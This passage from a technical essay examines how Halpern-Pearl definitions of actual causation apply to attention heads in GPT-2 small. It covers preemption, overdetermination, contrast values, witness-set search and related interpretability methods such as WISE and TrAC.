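| Preemption | b = 0 (backup) | Fails | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Overdetermination | a = 1 or b = 1, alone | Fails | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Overdetermination | The pair {a, b} | Passes | Not a cause (fails AC3) | Cause |
| AND pair | a = 1 or b = 1, alone | Passes | Cause | Cause |
| All three | c = 1 (upstream) | Passes | Cause | Cause |

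Noising and denoising cannot distinguish a primary head with an inactive backup from a head in an OR pair. The two cases differ under the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition, because when the other head is frozen at its actual value, the behaviour depends on the first head only if the other head was inactive.

### What it means to be part of a cause

AC3 has a small role in the preemption model. The pair {a, b} also satisfies AC2 if we set a to 0 and keep b at 0, but AC3 rules out the pair because the primary head satisfies AC2 alone. In the overdetermination model, AC3 determines whether the cause is a single head or a pair. In the 2005 version, each head qualifies alone, so AC3 rules out the pair. In the 2015 version, neither head qualifies alone, so AC3 allows the pair and rules out only larger sets such as {a, b, c}.

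*Causes and Explanations* states that AC3 always reduces a cause to a single variable. This is true of the 2001 version, but Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that it is not always true of the 2005 version. In the 2015 version, joint causes are common because OR-type redundancy produces them.

To some extent, "part of a cause" in the 2015 version is just another name for a cause. Halpern says that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts, and he proves that every such part is a cause in the two earlier versions. Someone who wants a list of the heads that contributed to an answer could include the parts.

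But a claim about the pair contains information that separate claims about the two heads leave out. In the 2005 version, each head is a cause in both the OR and the AND arrangement, so we can't tell from the verdict alone whether ablating one head would change the answer. In the 2015 version, two separate causes indicate an AND pair, and one joint cause indicates an OR pair. Halpern thinks this is arguably an advantage, though he grants that the earlier versions arguably have an advantage too, because they call each event a cause.

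Halpern and Pearl noticed the difference between the two arrangements in 2005, but they dealt with it in their theory of explanation. Lighting one match reasonably explains the forest fire if either of the two could have started it, but if the fire needed both, an investigator told about only one would still ask what else happened.

A researcher who applies the 2015 conditions to one head at a time will miss both a and b, as she would if she ablated one head at a time. Freezing other heads helps with preemption, but to find an overdetermining head she also has to test sets of heads.

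There can be very many of these sets. Halpern uses an example from Jonathan Livengood in which one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. In the 2005 version, each of the 17 votes is a cause of the victory. In the 2015 version, each set of eight of these votes is a cause, because at least eight voters would have to switch to change the result, making it 9 to 10. There are 24,310 such sets. If 17 heads shared a job in this way, a list of joint causes would be almost useless, and it would be more helpful to say that changing any eight of them is enough to change the answer.

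### Why Halpern changed the definition

The 2005 version is permissive because it lets the experimenter set other variables to values they never took. Halpern forbids this because, when we argue that Suzy broke the window, we point to what happened, which is that her rock hit and Billy's did not. He also gives several examples in which allowing such values identifies the wrong causes.

An early counterexample, from Hopkins and Pearl, forced the 2005 revision. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun, so D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In fact A loads, B doesn't shoot and C does. Under the 2001 version, we could set B to 1 and C to 0, and then the prisoner dies only if A loaded B's gun. A's loading therefore counts as a cause of death, although nobody fired that gun. The 2005 version blocks this by requiring part (b) to hold for every subset of the witness set.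 If we set only C to 0 and leave B at its actual value of 0, the prisoner lives even though A loaded, so part (b) fails. The problem doesn't arise in the 2015 version, because we can't make B shoot.

The revision did not deal with every such case. In an example of Brad Weslake's, a lamp is on if at least two of its three controls are in the same position, which can be −1, 0 or 1. Control A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1, so the match between B and C turns the lamp on. But if we move B to 1, the lamp depends on A, because it is on if A is at 1 and off if A is at 0. The lamp also stays on if A is at 1 and B returns to −1, so part (b) is satisfied, and A is a cause in the 2005 version. In the 2015 version, only B and C are causes, because we may not move B to 1 when we test A.

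Adding an option can have an equally strange effect. In the 17–2 election, the two votes for the loser are not causes of the winner's victory. Under the 2005 version, they become causes if we add a third candidate who receives no votes. We can then imagine eight of the winner's supporters switching to the third candidate, which makes the count 9, 2 and 8. If one of the two losing voters had also switched to the third candidate, the result would have been a tie, so that voter's actual choice seems to have secured the victory. Under the 2015 version, neither losing vote is a cause.

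The range of available values matters even more when causes contribute by degrees, as attention heads do. Halpern describes a river where the fish die after one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and another dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes only 50, each company is a cause under the 2005 version, but only the pair is a cause under the 2015 version.

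In the difficult case, the threshold is 80 kilograms, so only the larger company's waste would have been enough alone to kill the fish. In the 2015 version, only the larger company is a cause. In the 2005 version, whether the smaller company is also a cause depends on how much the larger one could have dumped. If the larger company could have dumped only 0 or 100 kilograms, the smaller company is not a cause. If the larger company could also have dumped 50 kilograms, the smaller company is a cause, because its 60 kilograms would have decided whether the fish died when added to those 50.

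If the kilograms were contributions to the logit difference, a weak head could become a cause of the answer because of values that a stronger head never took. The 2015 version removes this dependence on other heads' hypothetical values, although the experimenter still has to choose a contrast value for the head being tested. Halpern doesn't claim to know the right answer at 80 kilograms, since the law would often treat the smaller company as a contributor. He suggests handling such cases with degrees of responsibility and blame.

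The 2015 version has some support from a different line of work. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. It develops this idea into twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's. The equivalence makes the restriction to actual values look less like a device for avoiding counterexamples, though it does not prove the definition correct.

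### Objections to joint causes

Most people say that if two rocks hit a window at the same time, each throw caused it to break. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, notes that philosophers usually treat such cases as a reason to reject definitions that allow variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. He does not accept Halpern's joint causes as a legitimate answer to this objection.

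Fischer thinks it is a mistake to look for a single concept of causation. He distinguishes total causes, which pass the but-for test, from path-changing causes, which pass it when other variables are held fixed at their actual values, and contributing causes, which satisfy conditions like those in the 2005 definition. Every total cause is also path-changing, and every path-changing cause is also contributing. The primary head in the preemption model is path-changing, while each head in the overdetermination model is only contributing.

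He argues for keeping all three because they show how to prevent an outcome. For a total cause, we only need to intervene on the cause. For a path-changing cause, we also have to counteract the side effects of that intervention, which in the preemption model means ablating the primary head and keeping the backup silent. For contributing causes, we have to intervene on each one, so in the overdetermination model we would ablate both heads. This is a sensible way to report results about heads, since a researcher who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know which situation she is in. But the 2015 version can provide the same information if she reports the witness set along with the cause, and the joint cause {a, b} already identifies the heads to ablate.

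Requiring each overdetermining event to count as a cause also has an awkward consequence. In an example Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin has changed his mind and added no poison. Most people deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive, yet it is a cause in the 2005 version, because we can imagine that the assassin did add poison. In the 2015 version, it is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

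The equation for survival is "antidote ∨ no poison", and both are true. This has the same form as y = a ∨ b with both heads active. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values therefore can't count each simultaneous rock as a cause without also counting the antidote as one. Halpern concluded in 2008 that causation must involve more than structural equations, and he added a ranking of how normal different situations are. A world in which the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing is less normal than the actual one, so we may disregard it. To apply this to attention heads, someone would have to decide which outputs count as normal, and a head's average output is only one possibility.

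The preemption model has an equally awkward counterpart. Suppose the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Survival is again "antidote ∨ no poison", but now the poison is absent exactly when the antidote is. With c = 1, these are the equations of the preemption model, with the antidote as the primary head. All three Halpern-Pearl versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, because the victim would die if we held the poison fixed and removed the antidote. Halpern admits that this seems unreasonable and again appeals to normality.

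Lee and Bareinboim (2026) object in *Productive Actual Causation* that the 2015 version handles overdetermination only through joint causes and cannot distinguish a genuine cause from a switch that merely redirects an inevitable outcome. Their definition lets variables in the witness set take values they never actually had, but the set may contain only variables that do not respond when we change the candidate cause.

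Lee and Bareinboim's definition reverses Halpern's 2015 verdicts on the primary head in the two models. In the overdetermination model, b does not respond to a, so we may set b to 0, and each head is a cause by itself. This matches the ordinary judgement about simultaneous rocks. In the simplest preemption model, b does respond to a, so we may not freeze it, and the primary head is not a cause, even though it produced the behaviour while its backup was inactive. Lee and Bareinboim regard this form of preemption as a switch unless the model contains further variables that represent how the outcome came about.

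Hitchcock doubts that any definition will match all our judgements, and suggests that actual causation may be partly subjective, like justice. He does not think this makes the underlying causal structure subjective. In the overdetermination model, nobody disputes that the answer is still produced when either head is removed alone, but not when both are removed. People disagree about whether these facts make each head a cause or only the pair.

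## What must be decided before the conditions can be applied to attention heads?

In the two-head models, every variable is 0 or 1, so each value has only one alternative and the outcome has only one description. In GPT-2 small, a head outputs a vector of 768 numbers at each token position, and the logit difference can be any real number. Before applying AC1 to AC3, we have to decide what counts as the outcome, which alternative values a head may take, which other components we may freeze, and what the variables are. Each of these choices can change whether a head counts as a cause. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a paper on a vision model, notes that researchers often leave several such choices implicit, including the replacement value and the metric.

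### The outcome

AC1 requires an event, which either happened or did not. Almost any head is a but-for cause of the exact logit difference, so we need to define the event with a threshold, and which heads count as causes depends on the threshold we choose.

Suppose that head A adds 2 to the logit difference, head B adds 1, and the rest of the model adds 0.5. The total is 3.5, and removing a head sets its contribution to 0. The 2015 version then gives a different verdict at each of four thresholds:

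| Outcome: logit difference is | Without A (1.5) | Without B (2.5) | Without both (0.5) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Still true | Still true | Still true | Neither head is a cause |
| Above 1 | Still true | Still true | False | A and B are a joint cause |
| Above 2 | False | Still true | False | Only A is a cause |
| Above 3 | False | False | False | A and B are each a cause |

These heads neither compensate for nor amplify each other, but they look like an OR pair when the threshold is 1 and like an AND pair when it is 3. A joint cause may only mean that the model's output was far enough above the threshold for the behaviour to survive removing either head alone, so it doesn't prove that one head is the other's backup.

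A threshold of 0 for the logit difference is the least arbitrary, because it separates prompts where "Mary" has the higher logit from those where "John" does. But even when "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", a third word can have a higher logit than both. A head that lowers the logit of that word could be a cause of the model answering "Mary" without being a cause of "Mary" having a higher logit than "John".

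An outcome can also include details of how it came about. Lee and Bareinboim imagine that Alice and Bob each send a file to a server, which keeps only the first to arrive. Only Alice is a cause of the outcome "the server stored Alice's file", but either of them would have been enough for "the server stored a file", so that outcome is overdetermined. We could also define the outcome as "head 9.9 put 'Mary' ahead". Head 9.9 would then be a but-for cause despite its backups, but only because the definition already names it as the cause.

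The outcome may also be an event inside the model. Mueller examined how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list. An existing circuit for this task included an attention feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit didn't show what activated that feature. When Mueller made the feature's activation the outcome, he found earlier features that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

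Even if one event caused a second and the second caused a third, the first did not necessarily cause the third. In an example Mueller takes from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks, where many paths connect any two components. If a head caused head 9.9 to attend to "Mary", we still need to test separately whether that first head caused the model's answer.

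### The contrast value

AC2 requires only that some alternative value of the head changes the outcome. This is a real restriction if the only alternative is 0, but hardly any restriction if the alternatives are all possible vectors. For any head, we can choose an alternative output at the final "to" that is a very large vector lowering the logit of "Mary" and raising that of "John". AC2 lets us freeze all the later components, so nothing can counteract the change, and "John" wins. This works even for a head that contributed nothing. AC3 doesn't help, because a single head can't be reduced to a smaller cause. All 144 heads would therefore be causes of the answer.

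Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in reinforcement learning in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*. On a line from 0 to 100, an agent at position 49 pushes a block from 50 to 52, while an obstacle stands behind both at 20. The obstacle counts as a cause of the block's movement because it could have been directly in front of the block. If there were a thousand obstacles, they would all count as causes.

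For attention heads, the obvious remedy is to allow only values that the head takes on a stated set of reference prompts. The choice of prompts still matters. Suppose that the logit difference is 3.5 and head 9.9 contributes 2 of it:

| Contrast value | Head's contribution | Logit difference | Does "Mary" still win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Mean over prompts with three unrelated names | 0.2 | 1.7 | Yes |
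| Value on one such prompt | −0.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Value on a prompt whose answer is "John" | −2 | −0.5 | No |

In this invented example, the head is a cause only with the last contrast value. A prompt with unrelated names removes the head's support for "Mary", whereas a prompt whose answer is "John" makes the head support "John". Either comparison can be right, depending on the question. Lee and Bareinboim mention a proposal by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer that fits this case well. He suggests saying that one event rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. A claim about a head should then say that its actual output, rather than its output on a specified other prompt, caused "Mary" rather than "John" to win.

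Zero is the hardest of these values to defend. Mueller notes that researchers don't generally consider it principled unless a component's default value is 0. The mean is less disruptive, but it too may be a value that the head never takes. For example, if a head outputs +1 on half the reference prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0.

A value resampled from another prompt is at least one that the head really produces. According to *Size-Matched Nulls*, resampling became a common alternative to the mean through causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activations between prompts that are equivalent under a hypothesis. But a single resampled value is arbitrary, and if we try 1,000 of them, just one that changes the answer is enough to satisfy AC2. Chuck and colleagues suggest a stricter condition, α-necessity, which requires the outcome to change in at least a share α of cases. If α is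 50%, at least 500 of the 1,000 values must change the answer. They leave the idea for future work, and we would have to choose α, but a few extreme values would no longer be enough to make a head count as a cause.

Distant contrast values also produce larger interactions. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the outputs of six IOI heads gradually from their clean values to their corrupted ones, the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. So by changing a head's output a lot, we may learn more about how the model combines its parts than about what the head itself contributes.

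### The witness set

Under the 2015 version, we may freeze any of the 27 components (24 heads and three MLPs) that can respond to a change in head 9.9. Path patching would freeze all 24 heads, but AC2 doesn't specify which components to freeze.

The choice of what to freeze affects results on real heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored the name movers and their backups as two groups in GPT-2 small. With nothing frozen, the backups had the larger noising effect, 0.74 compared with 0.14 for the name movers. When the researchers froze later heads and averaged over many witness sets, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

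Freezing can also put the model in a state it never enters by itself. In the preemption model, where the backup follows b = c ∧ ¬a, we silence the primary head and hold the backup at 0 while the upstream head stays at 1. The equations never produce this combination, but y = a ∨ b still gives a sensible answer for it. A trained network also computes an output in such states, but its training doesn't ensure that the output reflects how the network normally works.

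Combining parts of two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. If we take the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, we get $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues also tested three common intervention techniques and found that all three moved internal states away from those the model has on ordinary prompts.

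This divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. If $h$ is a natural state and the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$, then adding a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$ doesn't change the product, since $W(h+v) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which produces the expected behaviour but which the model doesn't use on natural inputs. An experimenter could then see the answer change and attribute the change to the wrong mechanism.

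To test whether such cases can be detected, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Across 1.4 million interventions, they could tell which successes depended on a planted pathway by switching the pathways off.

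Distance from natural internal states did not reveal which interventions succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying these interventions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The misleading interventions tended to produce states closer to natural ones than the genuine interventions did.

Liu and Chen did better with a test of later neurons. It reruns the intervention while keeping each neuron within the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Frozen heads may well cause the second problem, because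 each is held at a value it really took.

Among unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia depended on neurons outside their natural range, but about 30% did in Qwen2.5-7B for one method on subject-verb agreement. These experiments replaced the residual stream at one position and did not freeze sets of heads, so they are only indirect evidence about AC2.

Searching for an intervention that works increases the risk. Liu and Chen also tested distributed alignment search, which learns which directions in a model's activations to swap. When they trained it on models with planted pathways that visibly affected individual neurons, 81–100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly from those pathways. A search for witness sets similarly keeps whichever combination changes the answer. If a head counts as a cause under only one unusual witness set,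 it would be unwise to trust the verdict without checking what the later layers did.

### The variables

In Lee and Bareinboim's switch example, a selector s sends current through one of two circuits, p = s and q = ¬s, and a light is on if either circuit carries current (y = p ∨ q). Suppose s = 1, so p = 1, q = 0 and y = 1. The light would be on for either setting of s, but the 2015 version still counts s as a cause. It lets us freeze q at 0, and setting s to 0 then makes p = 0 and turns the light off. A head that determined which of two other heads copied "Mary" would be such a switch.

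Lee and Bareinboim's alternative, productive actual causation, requires a cause to produce the outcome in a way that its alternative value would not. X = x is a cause of Y = y if some alternative value x′ and witness set W, with values w′, meet three conditions. W can include only variables that don't change when we set X to x′.

- C1 (dependence): Setting X to x′ and W to w′ changes the outcome, and no smaller selection from X and W could change it, whatever values we gave the witnesses.
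- C2 (production): A path of causal connections leads from X to Y outside W, and every intermediate variable on it changes value and is itself a cause of Y = y.
- C3 (asymmetry): In the model where X has been set to x′, X = x′ does not meet C1 and C2 for Y = y.

The selector fails C1. Both circuits respond to it, so neither can be a witness, and changing the selector alone leaves the light on.

Earlier definitions handle either the switch or preemption, but not both. Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens proposed in 2018 that a cause must produce the outcome and that some alternative value must not. This excludes the selector, but it also excludes Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the window if she had not thrown. Beckers's CNESS definition of 2021 compares the two values only along the same causal path, which lets both back in. Lee and Bareinboim give the following verdicts:

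| Definition | Is the selector a cause? | Is Suzy's throw a cause? | Is each of two simultaneous rocks a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern-Pearl, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Only as part of a joint cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens | No | No | Yes |
| CNESS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Productive actual causation | No | Yes | Yes |

The verdict on Suzy assumes a model with separate variables for the two throws and the two hits, but the preemption model of attention heads has less detail. With c = 1, its equations reduce to b = ¬a and y = a ∨ b, so the primary head is also a switch that turns the backup off. Lee and Bareinboim argue that a definition that doesn't count switches as causes must also reject preempting causes in a model like this one, because both cases have the same equations.

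We can change the verdict by adding one variable. Let r = c stand for the signal that the upstream head sends to the backup, so that b = r ∧ ¬a. The relevant runs are:

| Model | Run | c | r | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without r | Original | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without r | Set a to 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without r | Set a and c to 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without r | Set c to 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
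| With r | Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With r | Set a to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With r | Set a and r to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With r | Set r to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without r, setting a to 0 leaves the answer correct. The backup responds, so it can't be a witness. The upstream head doesn't respond, and setting both a and c to 0 makes the answer wrong. But setting c to 0 alone also makes it wrong, which violates the minimality requirement in C1. The primary head is therefore not a cause.

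With r as the witness, the primary head now counts as a cause because it meets all three conditions. Setting both a and r to 0 makes the model lose the correct answer, but setting only one of them to 0 does not, so C1 holds. The primary head feeds directly into y, which satisfies C2. When a is 0, the backup gives the correct answer. Changing a to 1 then keeps the answer correct whatever r is, so a = 0 doesn't meet C1, and C3 holds.

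In the model without r, the definition does not count the upstream head c as a productive cause, even though removing c destroys the answer, which makes it a but-for cause. Every path from c to y goes through the primary head a or the backup b. The primary head is not itself a cause, and the backup stays at 0 when we remove c, so C2 fails on every path. Adding r makes c a productive cause by way of the primary head. This assumes that C2 lets each intermediate variable have its own witness. The wording of C2 suggests otherwise, but Lee and Bareinboim allow it in their algorithm and in a worked example about a firing squad.

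The variable r only copies c, so every experiment on c, a, b and y gives the same result in both models. In a transformer, r would be the upstream head's contribution to the backup's input. The model includes r only if its variables include the connections between heads, not just whole head outputs. ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, already patches individual connections. If the backup depended on a different upstream head, that head could serve as the witness and we would not need r. Under the 2015 version, the primary head is a cause in both models.

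Lee and Bareinboim accept that verdicts depend on the model, and argue that this is an advantage because it exposes what people disagree about. They also point out that Halpern-Pearl verdicts can alternate indefinitely as one adds variables, as Halpern proved in 2016. Still, for attention heads, it seems a serious drawback to deny that c is a cause when removing it destroys the answer. A researcher who wanted to disable the behaviour would need to know about c. The productive definition is more useful as a check on heads that the 2015 version accepts, because it shows which of them might only be selectors.

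It would be hard to apply to a whole model in any case. The definition covers only single causes and requires each variable to have finitely many values. The algorithm is efficient only if each variable has few direct inputs and the causal paths are short, but a head in GPT-2 small's last layer reads the outputs of 132 earlier heads. Lee and Bareinboim tested the algorithm on random models with up to 20 variables.

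We must also decide whether to treat each head as one variable or as a separate variable at each token position. The Mary and John prompt has 13 tokens, so separating positions gives 1,872 variables instead of 144. If a head sends the same signal at two positions and either is enough, the whole head is a but-for cause, but under the 2015 version the two position variables are only a joint cause. The head outputs at the final "to" are the natural variables for a claim about which head wrote "Mary". A claim about how the model detected the repeated name also needs variables at the second "John".

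### Normality

Halpern responds to both switches and the bodyguard example by ranking situations according to how normal they are. Lee and Bareinboim prefer to settle the structural question first and treat normality separately. They also cite work by Tomasz Wysocki that found difficulties with Halpern's response when two scenarios are combined.

For attention heads, we could measure normality by how often a state occurs on ordinary prompts. This would exclude the enormous vectors that make every head a cause. But if we measured how often combinations of the heads' values occur, we would also exclude the state in which c = 1 and both a and b are 0, which never occurs naturally. We need that state to show that the primary head is a cause in the preemption model. We would therefore have to measure the frequency of each head's value separately, or we would fail to count the primary head as a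 cause, as the but-for test does.

Chuck and colleagues add that nobody can write out such an ordering by hand for a large system with continuous values. They instead learn from data the regions in which the outcome depends on only some of the variables. In the block example, the obstacle at position 20 is in a region where only the agent's position matters, so it is no longer a cause. They tested the method on simulated environments, including a small version of the game Breakout, but not on language models.

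### The A11 recipe

*A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a page from the Mechanistic Validity project, appears to be the only written procedure for applying AC1 to AC3 to individual heads. A script would search for the components that meet the conditions on each prompt, then count how often each component is a cause. The page lists the script as a stub awaiting implementation, and no version seems to have been published yet.

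The recipe's AC2 is too weak. It requires only that changing the candidate and some other variables, to any values, would change the outcome. Read literally, this makes nearly every head a cause, because we can choose other variables whose change would destroy the answer regardless of the candidate. The intended condition is probably that the outcome depends on the candidate once the other variables are set. Even then, the recipe lacks both part (b) of the 2005 version and the 2015 rule that witnesses keep their actual values. In the model with r, we could set the primary head to 0, and the answer would then depend on r. The recipe would therefore count r as a cause, even though r fed a backup that never became active.

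The proposed search has the same fault. It starts with all the other components ablated and restores them until the output depends on the candidate. Ablating a primary head may activate its backup, which could then look like a cause of the original answer. To follow the 2015 version, the script would have to freeze components at their original values instead of ablating them.

AC1 requires only that the candidate have its actual value, which may be 0, but A11 also interprets it as requiring a component to be active on the prompt. Suppose that a head n would suppress "Mary" but is silent on this prompt, and that the model answers correctly if the primary head is active and n is not (y = a ∧ ¬n). Setting n to 1 makes the answer wrong, so n = 0 is a but-for cause. In Lee and Bareinboim's example, a gardener's failure to water a plant causes it to die. Listing only active heads may be reasonable,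 but it adds a condition and requires a definition of "active" for components that nearly always output something.

The recipe also doesn't specify a threshold for the outcome or a contrast value for the head. *Slaying the Hydra* comes closest to implementing it, but takes only the idea of freezing from the Halpern-Pearl definition. It draws contrast values from a paired prompt and keeps the logit difference continuous, so each head gets a score instead of a yes-or-no answer about whether it is a cause.

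## Can the search for witness sets be made affordable, and does it find better circuits?

Under the 2015 version of the definition, one run of the model can show that a head satisfies AC2 if we already know which components to freeze. Finding them is difficult because GPT-2 small's 144 heads have $2^{144}$ subsets, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³. How many of these we need to consider depends on where the head is, because freezing a component only matters if changing the head would otherwise change that component.

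A head in the last layer can affect only the final MLP, so there are two witness sets to try. Head 9.9 can affect 27 components, which gives $2^{27}$ witness sets, or about 134 million. At a thousand runs a second, trying them all would take 37 hours for one prompt and one contrast value. A head in layer 0 can affect 132 heads and 12 MLPs, which again gives 2.2 × 10⁴³ witness sets.

### What exact methods can handle

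A general shortcut is unlikely to exist. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that checking a candidate cause under the 2015 version is complete for the complexity class $D_1^P$, citing Halpern's 2015 paper and later work by Gadi Aleksandrowicz and colleagues.

Problems in this class combine two questions, here AC2 and AC3. A yes to AC2 can be checked quickly given a suitable witness set and contrast value, and a no to AC3 can be checked quickly given a smaller set that also passes. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. For a single head, only the AC2 question remains, because there is no smaller candidate to rule out.

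The 2001 version appears to be harder still. Woydt and colleagues place it in the class $\Sigma_2^P$, following a 2002 analysis by Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz. For problems in this class, even a correct example may be slow to confirm, because we have to check that a condition holds in all of many cases. Part (b) of the 2005 version also requires this kind of check, because it covers every subset of the changes.

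Woydt and colleagues' algorithm, TrAC, finds every cause of an outcome under the 2015 version. It works backward from the outcome that did not happen. In the two-head models, the answer is wrong (y = 0) only if a = 0 and b = 0. To test the primary head with b frozen at its actual value, TrAC therefore checks whether that value is 0. In the preemption model it is 0, so the primary head is a cause. In the overdetermination model b is actually 1, so neither head is a cause alone and only the pair is a cause.

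Because TrAC works backward, it doesn't need to try contrast values one at a time, but it still has to find which variables to change and which to freeze. Each variable can belong to the candidate, the witness set or neither, so 144 heads allow up to $3^{144}$ combinations (about 5 × 10⁶⁸). On random true-or-false models with 15 variables, the average running time ranged from 0.3 seconds for the most sparsely connected models to 773 seconds for the densest, which had links between about 75% of pairs. With 16 variables, TrAC ran out of memory on a 32 GB machine. GPT-2 small is denser than any of these models, because 92% of its pairs of heads are in different layers, and the earlier head in each such pair can affect the later one. Its heads also output vectors instead of true or false.

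Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm for productive causes typically took under a second on models with 20 variables, but only when each variable had at most three direct inputs. In the same tests, their checker for the 2015 version exceeded its ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables.

### Averaging over witness sets

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search. It uses sampling to estimate how often a randomly chosen witness set makes the outcome depend on the candidate, instead of determining whether any witness set does.

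The version of their score that corresponds most closely to Halpern's definition multiplies three numbers for each candidate $X$ and witness set $W$:

$$\Phi(X,W) = p(X,W)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\varphi]\cdot \Pr_{x'}\big([X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w^*]\ \neg\varphi\big).$$

Here $p(X,W)$ is the probability of drawing this pair of sets, and $\mathbf{1}[\varphi]$ is 1 if the outcome actually happened and 0 otherwise. The last term is the probability that a randomly drawn alternative value $x'$ prevents the outcome while $W$ stays frozen. The candidate's score is the sum of $\Phi$ over all witness sets.

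Urbaniak and colleagues prove that every actual cause under the 2015 version has a score above zero, if the following conditions hold:

- Every pair of non-overlapping candidate and witness sets has some chance of selection.
- Every alternative value of the candidates has some chance of selection.
- No possible candidate is a fixed function of the others.
- If the values are continuous, the outcome varies continuously with the candidate, and some alternative value takes it clearly past the threshold.

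These conditions fit attention heads poorly. Once we fix the prompt, the heads in earlier layers determine those in later layers, so the third condition seems to rule out treating all 144 heads as candidates at once, though it would allow the heads of a single layer. The second condition allows the extreme vectors that make almost any head a cause, so nearly every head will score above zero. We would then learn very little from the guarantee and would have to compare the sizes of the scores.

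Conversely, under the same conditions, a score above zero shows that the outcome happened and that the candidate satisfies AC2, but not that it satisfies AC3, because if the primary head is a cause, the primary head together with an irrelevant head can also score above zero.

Urbaniak and colleagues show that the highest-scoring candidate satisfies AC3 if the sampling favours smaller candidates and if enlarging a candidate never makes the outcome easier to overturn. An OR pair violates the second condition, so the guarantee does not hold in the case where the 2015 version needs joint causes.

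Sampling can also miss a cause whose score is above zero. In the preemption model, the only relevant choice is whether to freeze the backup, so half of the witness sets reveal the primary head. Now suppose there are eight backups, any of which could produce the answer alone. We then have to freeze all eight, which happens in one witness set out of 256 if each has an even chance of being included. We would need about 770 draws for a 95% chance of finding that set at least once. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case, sampling takes as much computation as trying every set.

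They did much better than that on their own benchmark, a scaled-up version of the rock-throwing story. With an hour of computing time, exact enumeration reached 17 variables, while sampling reached between 73 and 145. Sampling identified the correct cause 85% of the time in models of up to 89 variables. They could reduce the computation by testing only small witness sets, because in this benchmark any set that contains a successful witness set also succeeds. This is not true of attention heads in general, because freezing more heads can hide an effect, as it does for the upstream head in the preemption model.

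Averaging also gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. In an example from Urbaniak and colleagues, one person drops a match next to a petrol pump. Another drops a match far away, where it happens to set light to a squirrel's tail, and the squirrel runs to the pump. Both people caused a fire under a definition that requires only that some witness set exists. The second person's score can be lower, because the fire depended on a fluke. This seems reasonable, but a head with many backups will also receive a low score, even if it produced the whole answer.

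### WISE and JuntaLearner

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this averaging to attention heads. Let $M$ now be a set of heads to patch, $W$ a set of later heads to freeze, $a$ the clean prompt and $a'$ the corrupted one. The witness-informed version of noising is

$$\text{NIE}_{M;W} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a)).$$

This is the drop in the logit difference when the heads in $M$ take their corrupted values, the heads in $W$ keep their clean values and everything else recomputes. The denoising version starts from the corrupted prompt and freezes the heads in $W$ at their corrupted values. Averaging either effect over randomly drawn sets $M$ and $W$ gives the witness-integrated set effect, or WISE.

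In the preemption model, if we freeze the backup half the time, the primary head's average effect is 0.5 and the backup's is 0.

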